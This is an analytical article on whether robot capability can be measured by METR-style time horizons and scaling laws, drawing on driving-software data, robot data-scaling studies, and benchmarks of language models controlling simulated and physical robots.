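| 4 minutes | 50% | 52% |
| 16 minutes | 23% | 45% |
| 64 minutes | 8% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

If applied only to the averages, METR's method would give both robots a horizon of four minutes. That is right for robot A, but robot B has no meaningful horizon because it does about as well on hour-long tasks as on 15-second ones.

The assumed slope, β, also affects how fast progress appears to be. If all the tasks in a benchmark are about equally long, a rise in the score from 80% to 90% means the horizon has doubled 1.4 times if β is 0.6, but 2.7 times if β is 0.3. METR lists task-level results for RLBench among the data it would like to have, and its summary of the findings gives no trend for the benchmark.

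### Tesla's driving software

METR had better data on Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers the car while a person supervises. The website Tesla FSD Tracker combines surveys with data from two independent apps to estimate the average distance between disengagements, which occur when the software stops driving, usually because the person takes over.

METR gave city and highway miles equal weight and converted distance to human time by assuming speeds of 30 and 60 miles per hour. It then multiplied the average time between disengagements by ln 2, or about 0.69. If the risk of a disengagement is the same in every minute, a car that averages 100 minutes between disengagements has a 50% chance of driving for 69 minutes without one. The time horizon for driving is therefore a constant multiple of the mean time between failures.

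The horizon grew by about 0.6 doublings a year, or one doubling about every 20 months. This was much slower than in the other fields, although METR considers it consistent with exponential growth. At that pace, a tenfold improvement takes five and a half years, compared with 13 months for a quantity that doubles every four months.

The data have clear weaknesses. Drivers may switch the software on only where they expect it to work well, which makes it look more reliable than it is. They may also take over when nothing is wrong, which makes it look less reliable. If either habit changed over the years, that would affect the trend.

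A bigger problem, according to METR, is that the robotaxi company Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla but doesn't publish the necessary data. Tesla's trend may be a poor guide to the best driving systems. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, though METR says the claim is hard to interpret. At the speeds METR uses, even 1,000 miles would correspond to a horizon of about 17 hours, longer than METR could reliably measure for language models in mid-2026. A car can have a long horizon because it does one thing well for a long time, yet in 2017 Waymo was still years away from running a large taxi service.

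### Does human time predict difficulty for a robot?

Moravec's paradox is the main reason to doubt that task length is a good measure of robot capability. People pick up a can of Coke in about a second because evolution and years of childhood practice have prepared them for it. A robot has neither advantage, so the time a person needs is a poor guide to how much sensing and control the task involves.

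A backflip also takes about a second, but most people can't do one. In some of its tests, METR accounted for human failures by using the total time randomly chosen people would be expected to spend before one succeeded. If one person in a thousand can do a backflip and every attempt takes a second, the backflip counts as a task of about 17 minutes. That is a thousand times as long as picking up the can, even though the backflip is often easier for a robot.

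In practice, robots have also done better on some long tasks than on some shorter ones. Honor's Lightning finished a half-marathon, which takes even the fastest people nearly an hour. Opening a granola bar takes a person a few seconds, but it was still unsolved on Holson's second list in early September. The two leading policies in RoboDojo's simulated tests also did better on the Long-Horizon tasks than on the Precision tasks. Those groups differ in more than length, but the result is hard to reconcile with length being the main source of difficulty.

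Task length can fail as a measure for language models too. METR found that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos of under two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slight decline to 50% gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. METR left video out of its main comparison because it suspects that questions about long videos usually take about as many steps to answer as questions about short ones. Pay for freelance programming jobs did not predict one model's success any better, so wages for physical work may also be a bad substitute for the time the work takes.

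Total running time can also overstate the length of a repetitive task. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. It counts only coherent pieces of work, such as debugging a complex program in which each fix reveals a new fault. By that rule, DYNA's 24-hour napkin run was a task of a minute or less, repeated 850 times.

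Even with repetition counted correctly, measuring a single task can produce an absurd horizon. If a person needs a minute to fold a napkin, as DYNA's claim about its robot's speed implies, a success rate of 99.4% and a β of 0.6 give a horizon of about six hours. That would mean DYNA's arms could complete half of all six-hour chores, which is implausible. For Figure's package sorting, with about three seconds per package for a person and 95% accuracy, the same calculation gives 90 seconds. The robots differ, but most of the 240-fold gap probably comes from using one narrow job to represent all jobs.

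### If every minute carries the same risk

Longer tasks can still be harder for a robot because they usually contain more steps that can fail, even if people find every step effortless. METR notes that the philosopher Toby Ord made this observation and pointed out that it implies an exponential curve instead of a logistic one. In its simplest form, the system has a constant failure rate λ per minute, so its chance of completing a task of t minutes is

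p = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/h), where h = ln 2 / λ

The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. A robot with a one-hour horizon completes half of its one-hour tasks, a quarter of its two-hour tasks and an eighth of its three-hour tasks. METR's calculation for Tesla uses the same assumption. The table compares this model with METR's curve for several slopes, always with a horizon of one hour:

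| Model | Length at 80% success | Length at 99% success | Success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's curve, β = 0.25 | 1.3 minutes | 0.01 seconds | 32% |
| METR's curve, β = 0.6 | 12 minutes | 18 seconds | 14% |
| METR's curve, β = 1 | 23 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 5% |
| Constant failure rate | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 0.4% |

All four robots have the same 50% horizon, but the length of task they complete 99% of the time ranges from a hundredth of a second to two and a half minutes. The first row shows why METR discards a test when most systems have a β below 0.25. At that slope, length affects success so little that the formula predicts near-certain success only for tasks that take almost no time.

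Ord's model only partly answers the objection from Moravec's paradox. A robot may fail much less often per minute when walking than when handling a wrapper, so a long walk can still be easier than a short job with the hands. But the model is persuasive within one kind of work, because a room with 14 scattered toys is harder to finish tidying than one with seven. Tidying, laundry and assembly could each have a sensible horizon, as METR reports separate ones for mathematics and computer use. A single horizon for "household work" would depend heavily on how many tasks of each kind the test included.

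Physical failure rates aren't constant either. In the pancake test, almost all of the weakest policy's failures came at one step, and a humanoid whose motors overheat gets more likely to fail as it works. But a robot that can recover from its errors does better on long tasks than the model predicts.

The model still helps us judge how far a robot is from being reliable. With a constant failure rate, going from 50% to 99% success on the same task requires a horizon 69 times as long, or about six doublings. That would take about two years if robots' horizons doubled every four months, as language models' do, and about ten years at the pace of Tesla's driving software. With METR's curve and a β of 0.6, it would take about two and a half years at the faster pace and nearly 13 at the slower one.

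### Designing a time horizon for robots

A valid test would begin by timing several people on every task, using the same objects and starting positions as the robot. METR's human testers know little about a project beforehand, so their times resemble a new employee's. People in a household test should likewise be new to the kitchen, because someone who knows where the pans are will be faster.

The evaluators should also time skilled operators who steer the same robot remotely. Suppose a person needs 20 seconds to do a task by hand and two minutes by remote control. A policy that completes half of such tasks has a horizon of 20 seconds by the hand timing and two minutes by the remote-control timing. A large gap suggests that the robot's body or the controls slow the work down. If operators succeed at tasks where the policy fails, as they did on RoboDojo's physical robots, the policy needs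 to improve.

Task lengths should run from a few seconds to at least an hour, with easy and fiddly tasks at every length. If all the short tasks involved picking up blocks and all the long ones involved cloth, β would partly measure the difficulty of handling cloth. The longest tasks should be coherent jobs, such as assembling a cupboard, rather than short tasks repeated many times, such as folding a large pile of identical towels. Some should be beyond the best current robots, to leave room for improvement.

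The test should also use rooms and objects that are new to the robot. Otherwise a company could raise its robot's horizon by practising the tasks. New settings make it harder to keep difficulty constant from year to year, so evaluators would need to retest some older robots in each new set of rooms.

Robot tests also need a time limit. METR can ignore how long a language model takes because models usually finish well before people do. A robot that works at a tenth of human speed would need ten hours for a task that takes a person one hour. Holson's limit of ten times the human time is one option, but a stricter limit would lower the measured horizon, so evaluators must publish the limit with the result. Any attempt in which a person helps the robot should count as a failure.

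Measuring robots this way would take a lot of time. METR's roughly 1,000 runs for one model could in theory finish in about a day, but restarts and checks extend that to one or two weeks. At the pace of Pantograph's six robots, 1,000 physical trials would take more than nine days. Trials of long tasks would take far longer. If a robot working at a fifth of human speed attempted 20 tasks six times each, and each task takes a person an hour, the trials would require 600 hours of robot time, not counting the time needed to put the objects back between attempts.

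For this reason, the 50% and 99% horizons need different trials. Evaluators can estimate the 50% horizon from a few attempts at each of many tasks, and the most useful tasks are those the robot completes some of the time. The 99% horizon requires hundreds of attempts at short tasks, where such reliability is possible. If a task takes a human 15 seconds and the robot works at a fifth of human speed, 300 attempts take just over six hours plus resets, which is practical for a small set of tasks. Evaluators should plot both horizons over several years instead of calculating one from the other, because a rising 50% horizon could hide a lack of progress in reliability.

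Before publishing any horizon, evaluators should check that longer tasks are harder for most of the robots. METR's threshold of 0.25 for the slope, β, would be a reasonable minimum, and the slope should also hold when evaluators analyse laundry, tidying and assembly separately. If it doesn't, success rates and speeds for each kind of work would be more informative than a horizon in minutes.

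## Do robot models improve predictably with more data?

Robot models usually get better with more data, often along a smooth curve, but the gains shrink as the data grows. This kind of relationship is called a scaling law. It relates performance to factors such as the amount of training data, the computation, or the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network), whereas METR's trend relates a language model's performance to its release date. Some of the best-known curves for robot models describe how well a model predicts recorded movements, not how often a robot finishes a job.

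### Why a scaling law is not a trend over time

The usual scaling law is a power law:

error = c · D^(−α)

If a model's error follows the power law error = cD^(−α), where D is the amount of data and c is a constant, the exponent α determines how quickly the error falls as data grows. Halving the error requires 2^(1/α) times as much data. With α = 0.25, that is 2⁴, or 16 times as much. Halving it again requires another factor of 16, or 256 times the original amount.

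Time doesn't appear in the formula, so it implies no rate of progress until somebody specifies how fast the data grows. Suppose the data doubles every T years, so that D = D₀ · 2^(t/T). Then

error = c · D₀^(−α) · 2^(−αt/T)

and the error halves every T/α years. If the data doubles every six months and α is 0.25, that takes two years. The error falls exponentially only because the data grows exponentially. If a company starts from nothing and collects the same number of hours every year, the error it had after one year halves by year 16 and halves again by year 256.

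### Early evidence from 2024

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin et al., 2024) measured how real robots' performance changes with more training data. People used handheld grippers to record themselves pouring water into a mug and placing a computer mouse on a mouse pad. They did this in 32 places, with a different bottle or mouse in each. The researchers trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 of these place-object pairs and tested them in eight new places with new objects. The whole project ran more than 15,000 real-robot trials, scored with partial credit.

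The gap between the robot's score and a perfect score shrank as a power law as the number of places and objects in the training data grew. The exponents ranged from about 0.45 to 0.84, so halving the gap took between 2.3 and 4.7 times as many places or objects. After about 50 recordings of the same object in the same place, more recordings stopped helping. Using this approach, four people recorded enough data in one afternoon to teach a robot two more tasks. It folded towels 87.5% of the time in new places and unplugged a charger 90% of the time.

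Each curve has only six points, and each policy does only one task. The formula predicts that scoring 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 combinations, a prediction the researchers left for others to test.

Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, searched 327 papers for scaling results and fitted a power law to each result with at least three data points. Across 131 results on data scaling, the median exponent was 0.217, so halving the failure rate takes about 24 times the data. The mean exponent was 0.389 for familiar tasks, which implies six times the data, and 0.155 for unfamiliar tasks, which implies almost 90 times.

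These exponents are uncertain. The fitted formula has three adjustable numbers, so it can usually pass exactly through three points whether or not the data follow a power law. Sartor and Thompson also kept only exponents that imply positive but diminishing returns, which excludes cases where more data made a robot worse. The typical study increased the data only tenfold, which is less than the increase needed for one halving.

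The highest success rates in each study averaged 67%. Raising that to 99% at the median exponent would take about ten million times as much data, or nearly 12 years of doubling every six months. This is not a forecast, but it shows how much data high reliability would require if nothing else improved.

### Generalist's scaling claims

Generalist, the company behind the phone-packing demonstration, has made some of the boldest claims about scaling. In November 2025, its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported a power law between the amount of pretraining data and the error after fine-tuning, measured as the difference between the movement a model predicts and the movement in a recording. The company had 270,000 hours of recordings and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. Its smallest model, with one billion parameters, stopped benefiting from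 more data, while models with six and seven billion kept improving.

Generalist also ran blind comparisons on real robots, in which more pretraining led to higher success rates. But its formula covers only prediction error, so a customer can't use it to calculate how much data would raise a success rate from 90% to 99%.

The next model, GEN-1, came out in April 2026. Generalist AI reports average success rates of 19% without pretraining, 64% for GEN-0 and 99% for GEN-1. These averages match its results for servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones, the three tasks for which it published comparisons. The company acknowledges that some other tasks did not reach 99%.

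More data can't explain most of that gain. The dataset less than doubled, to just over 500,000 hours, while the failure rate fell from 36% to 1%. A power law would need an exponent of almost 6 to match that drop, about seven times the largest that Lin and colleagues found. Generalist also credits better algorithms, more computation, learning from the robot's own experience, and changes to how the model runs.

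It is equally hard to tell whether the dataset is growing exponentially. If it grew exponentially from 270,000 to 500,000 hours in five months, its doubling time was a little under six months. But adding a steady 10,000 hours a week would have produced almost the same total, and at that pace the next doubling would take nearly a year.

Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) reports that prediction error kept falling over more than eight months of training. The company changed the model and the training method during that time, so this decline doesn't isolate the effect of data. On ten short, simple tasks, the model succeeded 59% of the time after one demonstration, and 83% after brief training on five minutes of data per task. The company writes that it does not yet see where the improvement will level off.

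### Newer studies that measure success

A comparison by Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, is more useful because it measured both prediction error and success on real robots. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model pretrained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers. For the scaling study, the researchers trained separate models on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of a set of about 20,000 hours. They gave every model the same further training on robot data, then tested it in unfamiliar places on four chores, including putting away shoes and tidying a sofa.

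Prediction error fell as the data grew. The success rate rose from 26% without pretraining to 53% with 2,500 hours of data, 69% with 10,000 and 75% with 20,000. From 2,500 hours upwards, the failure rate closely fits a power law with an exponent of 0.3, so halving it takes about ten times as much data. If that curve continued, 99% success would take roughly 800 million hours. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) also reports that success on real robots kept rising as pretraining data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours.

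Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, covered a much wider range, from 100 to 50,000 hours of first-person video of people using their hands. They then trained each model on 50 demonstrations of each of 50 simulated tasks. In familiar scenes, success stayed just below 90% regardless of the amount of video. In scenes with different backgrounds, lighting, clutter and table heights, it rose from 21.5% to 42.9%. The results followed a different formula:

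success = a + b · log₁₀(hours)

Each tenfold increase in video raised the success rate in the altered scenes by about eight percentage points. Under this formula, exponential growth in data produces only linear growth in success. If the data doubled every six months, a tenfold increase would take 20 months, and the success rate would rise by about five points a year.

The same team also tested the value of human video on real robots. On four tasks with a different tablecloth and lighting, the average success rate was 2.5% without pretraining on the video and 67.5% after pretraining on all 50,000 hours. In a separate comparison, adding 45,900 hours of human data to 14,600 hours of robot pretraining data raised the average success rate across 20 tasks from 20% to 30.5%, without any task-specific training.

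Ma and colleagues conclude that extra hours help more if the variety of tasks and scenes grows too. Their comparison needs some care because both series of models end with the same 5,000 hours of video, but one starts with 100 hours covering 62 tasks and the other with 100 hours covering 2,288. The first series improves more steeply, probably because its narrow data gave it a worse start. The practical lesson is much the same as Lin and colleagues': a team that can collect only 100 hours should spread them over as many tasks and places as possible.

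More data can even make a robot model worse. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) reports a test in which adding data from other kinds of robots lowered the success rate to 73.8%, and adding simulated data lowered it to 72.1%. On real robots, though, every pretrained version still did substantially better than one trained from scratch.

The amount of data needed also depends on how precise the robot must be. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) reports that the logarithm of the data required increases linearly with 1/(P − c), where P is the permitted error and c is a constant for the task. If tightening the tolerance from 4 mm to 2 mm above c takes 10 times as much data, then tightening it from 2 mm to 1 mm above c takes another 100 times as much, and from 1 mm to 0.5 mm above c another 10,000 times.

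The table shows what each of the main studies measured and how far outsiders can check it.

| Study | Prediction error | Success | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Often unrelated to real performance | Power law on real robots, with partial credit | Yes, data, code and models are public |
| Sartor and Thompson | Not studied | Power laws, 24 of 131 from real robots | Partly, through the original papers |
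| Generalist AI, GEN-0 | Power law | Higher on real robots, but no formula | No, data and models are private |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | Falls with more data | Rises on real robots | Partly, if Xiaomi releases the code and models as promised |
| Ma and colleagues | Not the main measure | Log-linear in simulation, higher on real robots with human video | Yes, data, code and models are public |

### The 100,000-year data gap

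Language model developers started with an enormous supply of text that people had written for other reasons. Robot developers had no such supply because hardly anybody had recorded camera images together with the matching motor commands.

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large model. The largest teleoperation dataset reported at the time held about one year of robot data, which many people and robots had collected in just under a year. At that pace, collecting enough robot data to match the model's training data would take about 100,000 years.

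Data collection has already sped up greatly. Generalist's 270,000 hours amount to 31 years, and Ma and colleagues report that DYNA's latest model used a million hours of human video, or 114 years. If that dataset doubled every six months, it would reach 100,000 years in about five years, compared with about 1,700 years if it grew by a steady 10,000 hours a week. But most of this new data comes from people rather than robots, so it lacks the motor commands that Goldberg considers necessary.

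A robot may not need as much data as a chatbot, either. VLAs start from networks that have already learned from text and images, and there is no obvious way to convert hours of reading into hours of folding laundry. The 800 million hours in the Xiaomi calculation come to about 90,000 years, which is close to Goldberg's figure only by coincidence.

### Where the missing data could come from

Companies can generate as much simulated data as their computing power allows. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained one policy on about 1,000 simulated robots with two, four or six legs, and it then controlled real robots without further training. Handling objects is harder to simulate because friction and tiny changes in shape affect the result. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Simulation may still be useful for showing a robot what to do.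 GEN-1.5 copied tasks from simulated demonstrations even though its pretraining included no simulated data.

Human video is plentiful, and Goldberg estimates that YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of it. But he considers recovering exact hand movements from flat images extremely difficult and expected no solution in the foreseeable future. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that hand movements matter, as Goldberg argued, but that rough estimates of them are already useful. Most of their 50,000 hours came from internet video with estimated hand positions, although they discarded more than half of the original footage. In one test with new backgrounds, success was 13% after pretraining on video alone and 34.8% when about half of the video also came with hand movements. In *RotVLA* (2026), adding human video to robot data also helped in simulation, and Figure's trial in 30 homes provides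 evidence from real robots.

Wearable and handheld devices record the movements directly. Generalist uses "data hands", wearable pincers described in *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. People can work at normal speed and feel what they are touching, unlike most teleoperators. Generalist says it pretrained GEN-1 without robot data and then needed about one hour of it per task. Xiaomi, by contrast, used more than 7,200 hours of its own robot data to adapt its model to robots and ordinary instructions. The devices can lose track of their position, and Lin and colleagues could use only about 90% of their recordings. Pincers also can't capture everything a five-fingered hand does.

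Goldberg favours collecting data from robots already in commercial use. He proposes combining learned policies with conventional engineering to make robots reliable enough to sell, then using data from their work to improve them and teach them related skills. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted over 100 million packages. That far exceeds the one-year teleoperation dataset, and it includes rare failures that might never occur in a laboratory. But most of it comes from one kind of job, and Lin and colleagues' results suggest that repetition soon stops helping. Humanoids may not add much variety soon. According to Understanding AI, many of those in use do one of four jobs: moving fairly rigid objects, turning packages, packing boxes or folding clothes.

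### How robot scaling differs from language scaling

The evidence on computation is much weaker for robots than for language models. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes power laws for language models, some of which span more than seven orders of magnitude. Sartor and Thompson found only one robotics paper that varied computation and reported success rates. *RoboJEPA* (2026) has since measured how computation affects the prediction error of a world model for robots. A plain power law was two to three times worse at extrapolating than a formula whose exponent changes with scale.

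Bigger models help robots too, but data currently seems to matter more. In Xiaomi's tests, success rose from 61% to 75% when the model roughly doubled in size to five billion parameters, but only to 79% when it doubled again. *ScaleVLA* (2026) increased model size from two billion to 552 billion parameters, and success on one simulated benchmark rose from 39.4% to 77.4% with five demonstrations per task. If size were the only difference, halving the failure rate would take about 50 times as many parameters, close to the 56 times in Sartor and Thompson's analysis. Larger models also need more computation for every movement, which is a problem for robots that have to react quickly.

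Robot data is harder to combine than text because robots have different bodies. A command that closes one robot's gripper may do something else on another robot. Even recordings of human hands use different coordinates. When Ma and colleagues converted the hand movements from four datasets to a common format, success in scenes with new backgrounds rose from 43.2% to 52.2% without any additional data.

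Sartor and Thompson report a mean exponent for data of 0.276 for robots, compared with 0.076 for language, and argue that robot performance therefore improves faster with scale. These exponents don't show which kind of model becomes useful faster, because they are based on different measures of performance. The robot exponent is based on how often a task fails, while the language exponent is based on the probability a model assigns to the correct next word. A small improvement in word prediction can make a large difference to a chatbot's answers.

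Prediction error can be a misleading measure of robot performance. *Physical AI* cites a study in which the version of a policy with the lowest prediction error on new recordings succeeded significantly less often than the best version. One likely reason is that the error is averaged over the time an arm spends moving through empty air, as well as the contact, while success may depend on half a second of contact.

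Prediction error and performance on real robots sometimes improve together. They did in Xiaomi's tests, and *Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation with Real-Life Human Activity Videos* (2025) reports that models which predicted human hand movements more accurately also did better on real robots. Prediction error therefore seems like a reasonable way to check whether more pretraining data is helping, but developers still need robot trials to decide which version of a policy to use.

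## Do better language models make better robots?

Newer language models generally control robots better than older ones, but the software between the model and the motors can matter just as much. Language models are improving quickly for reasons that have little to do with robots, and their time horizons, as measured by METR, have been doubling every few months. If those gains carried over to robots, robot capability could follow a similar trend even if robot data stayed scarce.

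### Planning, code and direct control

A language model can plan a robot's tasks while a separately trained policy controls its movements. Google's SayCan, from April 2022, was an early example. To clean up a spill, its language model listed steps such as "obtain a rag", and separate software turned each step into movements. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* explains that the model's general knowledge helped it choose sensible steps, such as fetching a rag rather than a placemat. But a planner can't make the robot do anything its movement software can't do.

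A language model can also write and run control code itself. It looks at camera images, writes a short program that moves the gripper, runs it, checks the result and revises the program, much as a coding agent fixes a bug. In the most extreme version, called direct control, the model chooses every movement command.

VLAs combine the two kinds of model in one network. Google built the first, RT-2, in 2023 with 130,000 robot demonstrations. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* reports that when researchers told a robot running RT-2 to "move coke can to Taylor Swift", it moved the can to her photo, although she had never appeared in its robot data.

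But VLAs get their knowledge from fairly small language models, because a robot needs each new command quickly. RT-2's largest version produced only one to three commands a second. Physical Intelligence's π0, with 3.3 billion parameters, needs 73 milliseconds to produce one second of movement. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is estimated to have trillions of parameters and pauses for seconds at a time.

### One model, very different scores

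*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, tested successive Claude models and some rivals with several kinds of robot and control. The overall score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic has an interest in its own models, but the study reports many failures. When controlling a simulated arm directly, no model completed more than 5.5% of a set of kitchen tasks, whereas MolmoAct, a specialised VLA, manages 86%. No model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor, even though the researchers paused the simulation while the model generated its response. Controlling a legged robot in real time would take about 83 commands a second, and the models produced fewer than one every two seconds.

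A simple tool improved the arm's performance more than several generations of models did. Berman and colleagues gave the models a cursor that they could move over the camera image to identify the object under it and get its distance. On a subset of ten tasks, Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32%.

Access to information can matter even more. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an unmodified coding agent succeeded 84.9% of the time on LIBERO, the benchmark from which Berman and colleagues adapted their kitchen tasks. The agent had privileged access to the simulation's state, while Berman and colleagues' models had to find the objects in pictures. Because the 84.9% result dates from January 2026 and Berman and colleagues' 5.5% result from July, plotting the two by date would make language models appear to have gotten much worse.

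The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes a test of code-writing models on seven handling tasks. The models did worse when the researchers removed the human-designed building blocks, but automated debugging and a growing library of reusable functions narrowed the gap.

The best evidence that better language models make better robots comes from Anthropic's experiments with a robot dog. Anthropic says Claude's progress there came from general scaling, not from a concerted effort to improve its robotics. But progress has not been steady. In Berman and colleagues' navigation tests, Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 had similar overall scores. From 4.6 to 4.7, the score for noticing and correcting an incomplete turn rose by 24 points, but the one for getting around invisible walls fell from 15% to 3%.

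### Nine models and a simulated humanoid

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (25 November 2026) allows a cleaner comparison because every model took the same test. Nine models each wrote and ran code to control a simulated Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. A separate controller kept the robot balanced.

The ten tasks were:

- playing a melody on a toy piano, making a checkmating move in chess and adding a number on an abacus
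- carrying a box to a shelf, loading a dishwasher and loading a washing machine
- fitting a part onto a cart, pouring water through a coffee dripper and watering plants
- walking through a warehouse without moving any packages

For each task, a model had five practice runs in different scenes and kept only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. Each attempt earned 100 points for full success and fewer for partial progress, and the final score is the average over all ten tasks.

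GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 points and completed 61 of its 100 attempts. It succeeded in every attempt at the piano, abacus, cart and warehouse walk tasks, which account for 40 of its 61 successes. Every other model also completed the warehouse walk every time. No model put any laundry into the washing machine, and only five dishes ended up in the rack in 90 attempts.

The robots' hands caused much of the trouble. In every successful attempt to carry the box, the robots pressed it between their palms without closing their fingers around it. In an extra experiment, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, even though they had the information that it was fragile.

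Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, lists all nine scores. Three of the models had a predecessor in the same test:

| Family | Earlier model | Later model | Gain | Ratio | Ratio without the warehouse walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Astra | 46.1 (GPT-6) | 71.0 (GPT-6.2) | 24.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT Sol | 33.1 (GPT-6.1) | 53.7 (GPT-6.2) | 20.6 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Claude Fable | 29.1 (5.1) | 57.5 (5.2) | 28.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

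The other three models scored between 45.5 and 48.2. They were Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Argon.

These are large gains in a short time. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than three months before Artificial Analysis published the test. All three families improved by more than 20 points, so the gains are unlikely to be luck.

But two scores per family are too few to show a trend, and the apparent growth rate depends on which tasks are counted. Both versions of Claude Fable got full marks for the warehouse walk, so the score nearly doubled with that task included and rose by a factor of 2.5 without it. Another gain of the same size would take GPT Astra to 96 points, almost the maximum.

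Because the scores include partial credit, they also don't show how much the number of completed tasks grew. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0, so its 39 failures must have earned about 26 points each on average. GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1, so it completed at most 46 attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed at least about a third more. If GPT-6 Astra's failures also earned 26 points each, it completed only about 28 attempts, and the number of successes more than doubled.

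### Trials on physical robots

Artificial Analysis began its robot tests in October 2026 with AA-Robotics v0.1, in which language models controlled physical robot arms in its laboratory. The preview's results can't be used as an earlier point on the humanoid's trend line, because an arm fixed in place doesn't have to walk or coordinate two hands.

Robocurve has found a much bigger jump on a physical task, placing a block in a bowl. Understanding Robots reports a success rate of 5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 95% for GPT-6 Astra. The odds of success rose by a factor of 361, or more than eight doublings. Household chores in general have almost certainly not become 361 times easier for robots, and the two models come from different companies.

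Speed remains a problem. Claude Opus 5 took seven minutes to put a block in a bowl covered with paper, a task that Generalist had used to show off its specialised GEN-1.5 model, which took seven seconds. Haoxiang You, a PhD student at Yale, said that Astra's abilities had "kind of shocked people" in robotics but that it was currently "not very useful".

Pantograph compared Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 in 160 trials on six robots, but Understanding Robots gives no scores. If each model had half of those trials and succeeded about half the time, the test could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 22 percentage points. It could confirm a jump like the one with the block, but it had too few trials to measure a modest gain from one model to the next.

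### When the controls improve instead of the model

Robocurve also tested what happens when the model stays the same and the control software changes. It asked Astra to stand three bottles upright with physical robot arms, first with the original controls and then with modified ones. The modified controls let the model adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, without another call to the model after each one. Laurente-Ticong reports these results:

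| | Original controls | Modified controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average AI cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

Counting the half of the original attempts that failed, the AI cost per success fell from about $329 to $13, a factor of 26. If the controls had not affected reliability, a difference in success rates this large would occur only about 3% of the time. The improvement in reliability is probably real, but ten attempts are too few to measure its size accurately. Other laboratories can run similar tests because Robocurve's evaluation software is open source, according to Y Combinator's *Robocurve*.

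Suppose an evaluator had tested an older model with the original controls and, a few months later, a newer one with the modified controls. The success rate would have doubled, and most readers would have credited the newer model, even if the two were equally capable. To separate the effects, the evaluator would need to test both models with both sets of controls. Some of the software gains, such as those from removing unnecessary waiting between commands, are also available only once.

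However, better language models can produce better control software. Robocurve developed the modified controls with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In Artificial Analysis's test, the models wrote their own control code, so the test partly measured their programming skill. Crediting such gains entirely to "software" would understate how much language models help robots.

Coding agents can also train a movement policy instead of controlling the robot directly. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* describes ENPIRE, in which agents at eight robot stations edited the training code, tested the resulting policies on their robots and shared what worked. The policies succeeded up to 99% of the time on tasks such as cutting a cable tie. With eight agents instead of one, the time needed to master pushing a T-shaped block into position fell from about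 five hours to two.

This approach avoids the speed problem because the language model finishes its work before the robot starts the job. The sim-to-real gap remains, however. All three coding agents in the study solved the block task in simulation, but two failed on real robots.

### Can planning and movement be separated?

Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics startup Genesis AI, expects a division of labour. He told Understanding AI that robot-model companies should build skills lasting five to ten minutes, while general-purpose AI companies solve long-range planning. This would benefit Genesis AI by leaving a hard problem to other companies, but there are also good technical reasons for it. A policy has to react to a slipping glass within a fraction of a second, and a model of Astra's size can't do that or run on board a robot. On RoboDojo, Astra was also much better at tasks that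 need knowledge than at precise movements.

Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot làm trọn vẹn công việc* reports similar results from Robots' Last Exam, which simulates complete jobs in places such as cafés, shops and warehouses. When nine models controlled free-floating grippers and a movable camera, Claude Fable 5.2 completed five of 16 jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. None of the nine completed any when they had to control a simulated robot with a body and two arms. Claude Fable 5.2 could evidently plan at least some of the jobs, so controlling the body was probably the main obstacle. Sixteen jobs is a small sample, though, and a model that completes one job in ten on average would have about a 19% chance of completing none.

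Understanding AI counters that during one step, people often learn something that changes the whole plan. Suppose a robot is making an omelette and finds that the egg carton is suspiciously light. If its movement policy reports only "carton lifted", the planner will move on to heating the pan. Engineers could make the policy report the weight as well, but they can't anticipate everything a planner might need.

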